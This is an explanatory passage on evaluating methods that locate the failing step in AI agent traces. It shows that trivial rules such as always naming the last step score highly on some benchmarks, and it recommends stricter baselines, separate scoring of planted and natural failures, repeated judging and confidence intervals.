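In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif tested how well a method can score without reading a trace at all. They tried three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The last-step rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs, all from SILENT-Bench, a collection that they built from τ-bench tasks. It did much worse elsewhere:

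| Runs | Best fixed position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SILENT-Bench retail, Llama 8B agent | Last | 96% |
| SILENT-Bench airline, Llama 8B agent | Last | 88% |
| SILENT-Bench airline, Llama 70B agent | Last | 67% |
| SILENT-Bench airline, Gemma agent | Last | 41% |
| SILENT-Bench airline, Qwen agent | Last | 15% |
| Who&When, shorter runs | First | 16% |
| Who&When, longer runs | Last | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Middle | 5% |

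The high scores come from how Naagarajan and Streif label omissions. When an agent makes a harmful change to the database, a program can replay the run and find the point after which the correct final state can no longer be reached. When an agent stops too soon, no such point exists, so they label the give-up point described earlier, which is usually the last step. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failed runs checked. On those 66, guessing a fixed position does little better than chance. The Qwen agent made harmful changes more often than most, which is why the last-step rule fails on its runs.

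The shortcut also works on much of *Who&When Pro*, although the errors there are planted. Xu and Gao tested a rule that picks either the last step or the one before it, depending on which worked better for each agent system. The rule was right in 51.4% of the text runs, but its accuracy ranged from 78.8% for one system to 0% for another.

The 82.0% reported in *RecordRoute* comes from a test that left out sets of tasks but included runs from the same agent systems in the training data. When the developers left out whole agent systems, the score fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always naming the last step. More than half of the text runs come from one system, so it dominates these totals. If each system counts equally, *RecordRoute* averages 55.0%, and the last-step rule would average about 29% based on Xu and Gao's figures. The trained system has therefore learned something that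 carries over to unfamiliar agents, but much less than the 82.0% suggests.

### What to demand of a new method

A new method should first have to beat the trivial rules. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting its lead over the best fixed position,

L = Acc(method) − Acc(best fixed position).

The position for a fixed-position rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that the rule gains nothing from fitting the test data. The comparison should also include random choice, which scores 19.1% on the shorter Who&When runs, more than any of the three fixed positions. Where errors are planted, it should also include a classifier that sees one step at a time, since position rules miss the cues in the wording.

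A single difference in accuracy can hide how many errors each method finds that the other misses. In 168 video runs from *Who&When Pro*, GPT-4.1 found the error in 12 fewer runs than the last-step rule did. It found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but missed 39 that the rule found. Xu and Gao recommend reporting both counts.

Planted and natural failures need separate scores, because a combined score depends on the proportion of each. Collections of natural failures are now large enough to be scored on their own. LongRCA Bench, from Zhang and colleagues, has 1,140 failed runs without planted errors. Traverse, the collection in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), has 885 natural failures in coding, computer use and science, with human-checked labels. It also has 538 successful runs, which can reveal whether a judge reports a mistake in every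 run. When Shen and colleagues gave ten successful runs to each of the newest judges in their study, one judge reported a mistake in eight and another in all ten. A successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later repaired, so these aren't all false alarms, but a mistake that a judge reports in every run does little to explain why some runs fail.

Scoring should also accept several answers when the trace supports them. *CatchBench* (2026) describes TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent traces in which people marked 841 errors. A single label per run would discard most of them. The official rules for *Who&When Pro* already allow several answers for some runs. Accepting more answers makes guessing easier, so the trivial rules must be scored the same way. DoVer and ReplayRCA score by repair, which needs no labels and accepts any step where a repair works, but that step may not have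 caused the failure.

Finally, a method needs to be run more than once because a judge's answer can vary. Repetition may also improve the diagnosis. In the MP-Bench experiments, GPT-4.1's ranking score on the longer agent runs rose from 0.44 with three answers to 0.46 with ten. Combining one answer from each of three different models scored up to 0.50, which suggests that adding another model helps more than asking the same one again.

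Repeating the judge doesn't make a small test set any larger. Who&When has 58 longer runs, so a method that finds 30% of the causes has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 58) = 0.06,

and a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 42%. A lead of five points on this set amounts to three runs.
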